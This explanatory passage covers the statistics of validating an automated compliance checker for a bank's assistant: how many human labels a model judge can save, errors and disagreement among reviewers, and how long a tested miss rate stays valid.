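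The number of human labels saved depends on how closely model labels agree with them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), comparing translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with plenty of unlabelled data, the share saved is about the squared correlation between human and model scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can save more than this when scores are yes-or-no.

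When misses are rare, a model that agrees with human labellers on nearly every reply may still save little human labelling. Suppose one unflagged reply in 2,000 is a violation, and the model identifies 80% of these but wrongly labels one compliant reply in 1,000 as a violation. It labels 99.9% of replies correctly, yet the squared correlation is only 0.23, so the bank reduces the number of human labels it needs by less than a quarter. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that the advantage of corrected model labels is greatest for rates near 50%.

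Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. They note that in earlier studies the judge was rarely worth more than 50% extra labels, a saving of about a third. A bank with a small checker can do better by using a much stronger judge. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the checker, the bank could need as little as an eighth of the labels. However, both models read the same new text and may misread it in the same way, in which case only the human labels reveal the error.

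*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) extends the method to setting a threshold. Its procedure starts from the most cautious setting and loosens it until an upper confidence bound on the error reaches the target. In a test on photographs with 130 human labels, a version based on a large-sample approximation exceeded its error limit 18% of the time instead of the allowed 10%. The versions with exact guarantees stayed within that 10%, but were more cautious. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set and builds them into a statistical test that is also valid for small samples.

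### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. When violations are rare, even a small error rate among reviewers can invalidate the test. Suppose reviewers read 5,900 replies, recognise all 59 violations, and wrongly label 1% of the compliant replies as violations. A perfect checker would pass those 58 mislabelled replies, but each would count as a miss, so its measured miss rate would be about 50%.

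A second reviewer could recheck the 117 supposed violations without seeing the checker's verdicts. Rechecking only the ones the checker passed would take less work but would be biased, because it could only correct labelling errors that count against the checker.

Overlooked violations are more dangerous, because they make the checker look safer than it is. Suppose the checker misses 10 of 100 violations, and reviewers recognise the 90 it caught but only half of the 10 it missed. They would measure a miss rate of 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, when the true rate is 10%. Reviewers and checkers may well overlook the same violations, since subtle wording is hard for both. A second reviewer would also have to read a sample of the replies that the first one passed, because rechecking the supposed violations can't reveal the overlooked ones.

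Sometimes reviewers disagree because the rule is unclear, and neither is wrong. The guarantee then applies to the interpretation behind the labels, and if a regulator later settles on a different one, the miss rate can change even if the replies stay the same. A few decided cases can convey an interpretation efficiently. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied automatic judges of search results and found that 16 human labels per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade of relevance. The labels probably helped because the written guidelines didn't settle where assessors drew the lines between grades. The bank could similarly give its reviewers and its checker a few borderline replies that the compliance office has ruled on, as long as it keeps those replies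 out of the test.

The bank should also keep all 5,900 replies, including the compliant ones. When new guidance arrives, reviewers can then rejudge the replies it affects and still have a random sample. If the bank kept only the 59 violations, it would have no record of the previously compliant replies that now count as violations.

### How long the guarantee lasts

The guarantee holds while new violations resemble the tested ones, and no formula predicts how long that will be. An update to the checker ends the guarantee immediately, because the bank tested a different model. An update to the assistant can change how violations are worded, and so can customers who learn which requests get through.

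The bank can leave a margin for gradual change, as it could when calibrating on old rules. To allow for a shift of 3 percentage points in the mix of violations, it must show a miss rate below 2%, which takes 149 violations with no misses. But the 3-point margin is an assumption, and the bank can only check whether it still holds by labelling new cases.

Continuous random review provides those labels. If reviewers read 100 random replies a day and 1% break the rule, they find about one violation a day. If the miss rate jumps to 20%, they see the first miss after about five days on average. A rise from 2% to 8% is much harder to notice, because the first miss takes about 12 days on average and a single miss could easily be chance. If only one reply in 1,000 breaks the rule, these waits are ten times as long.
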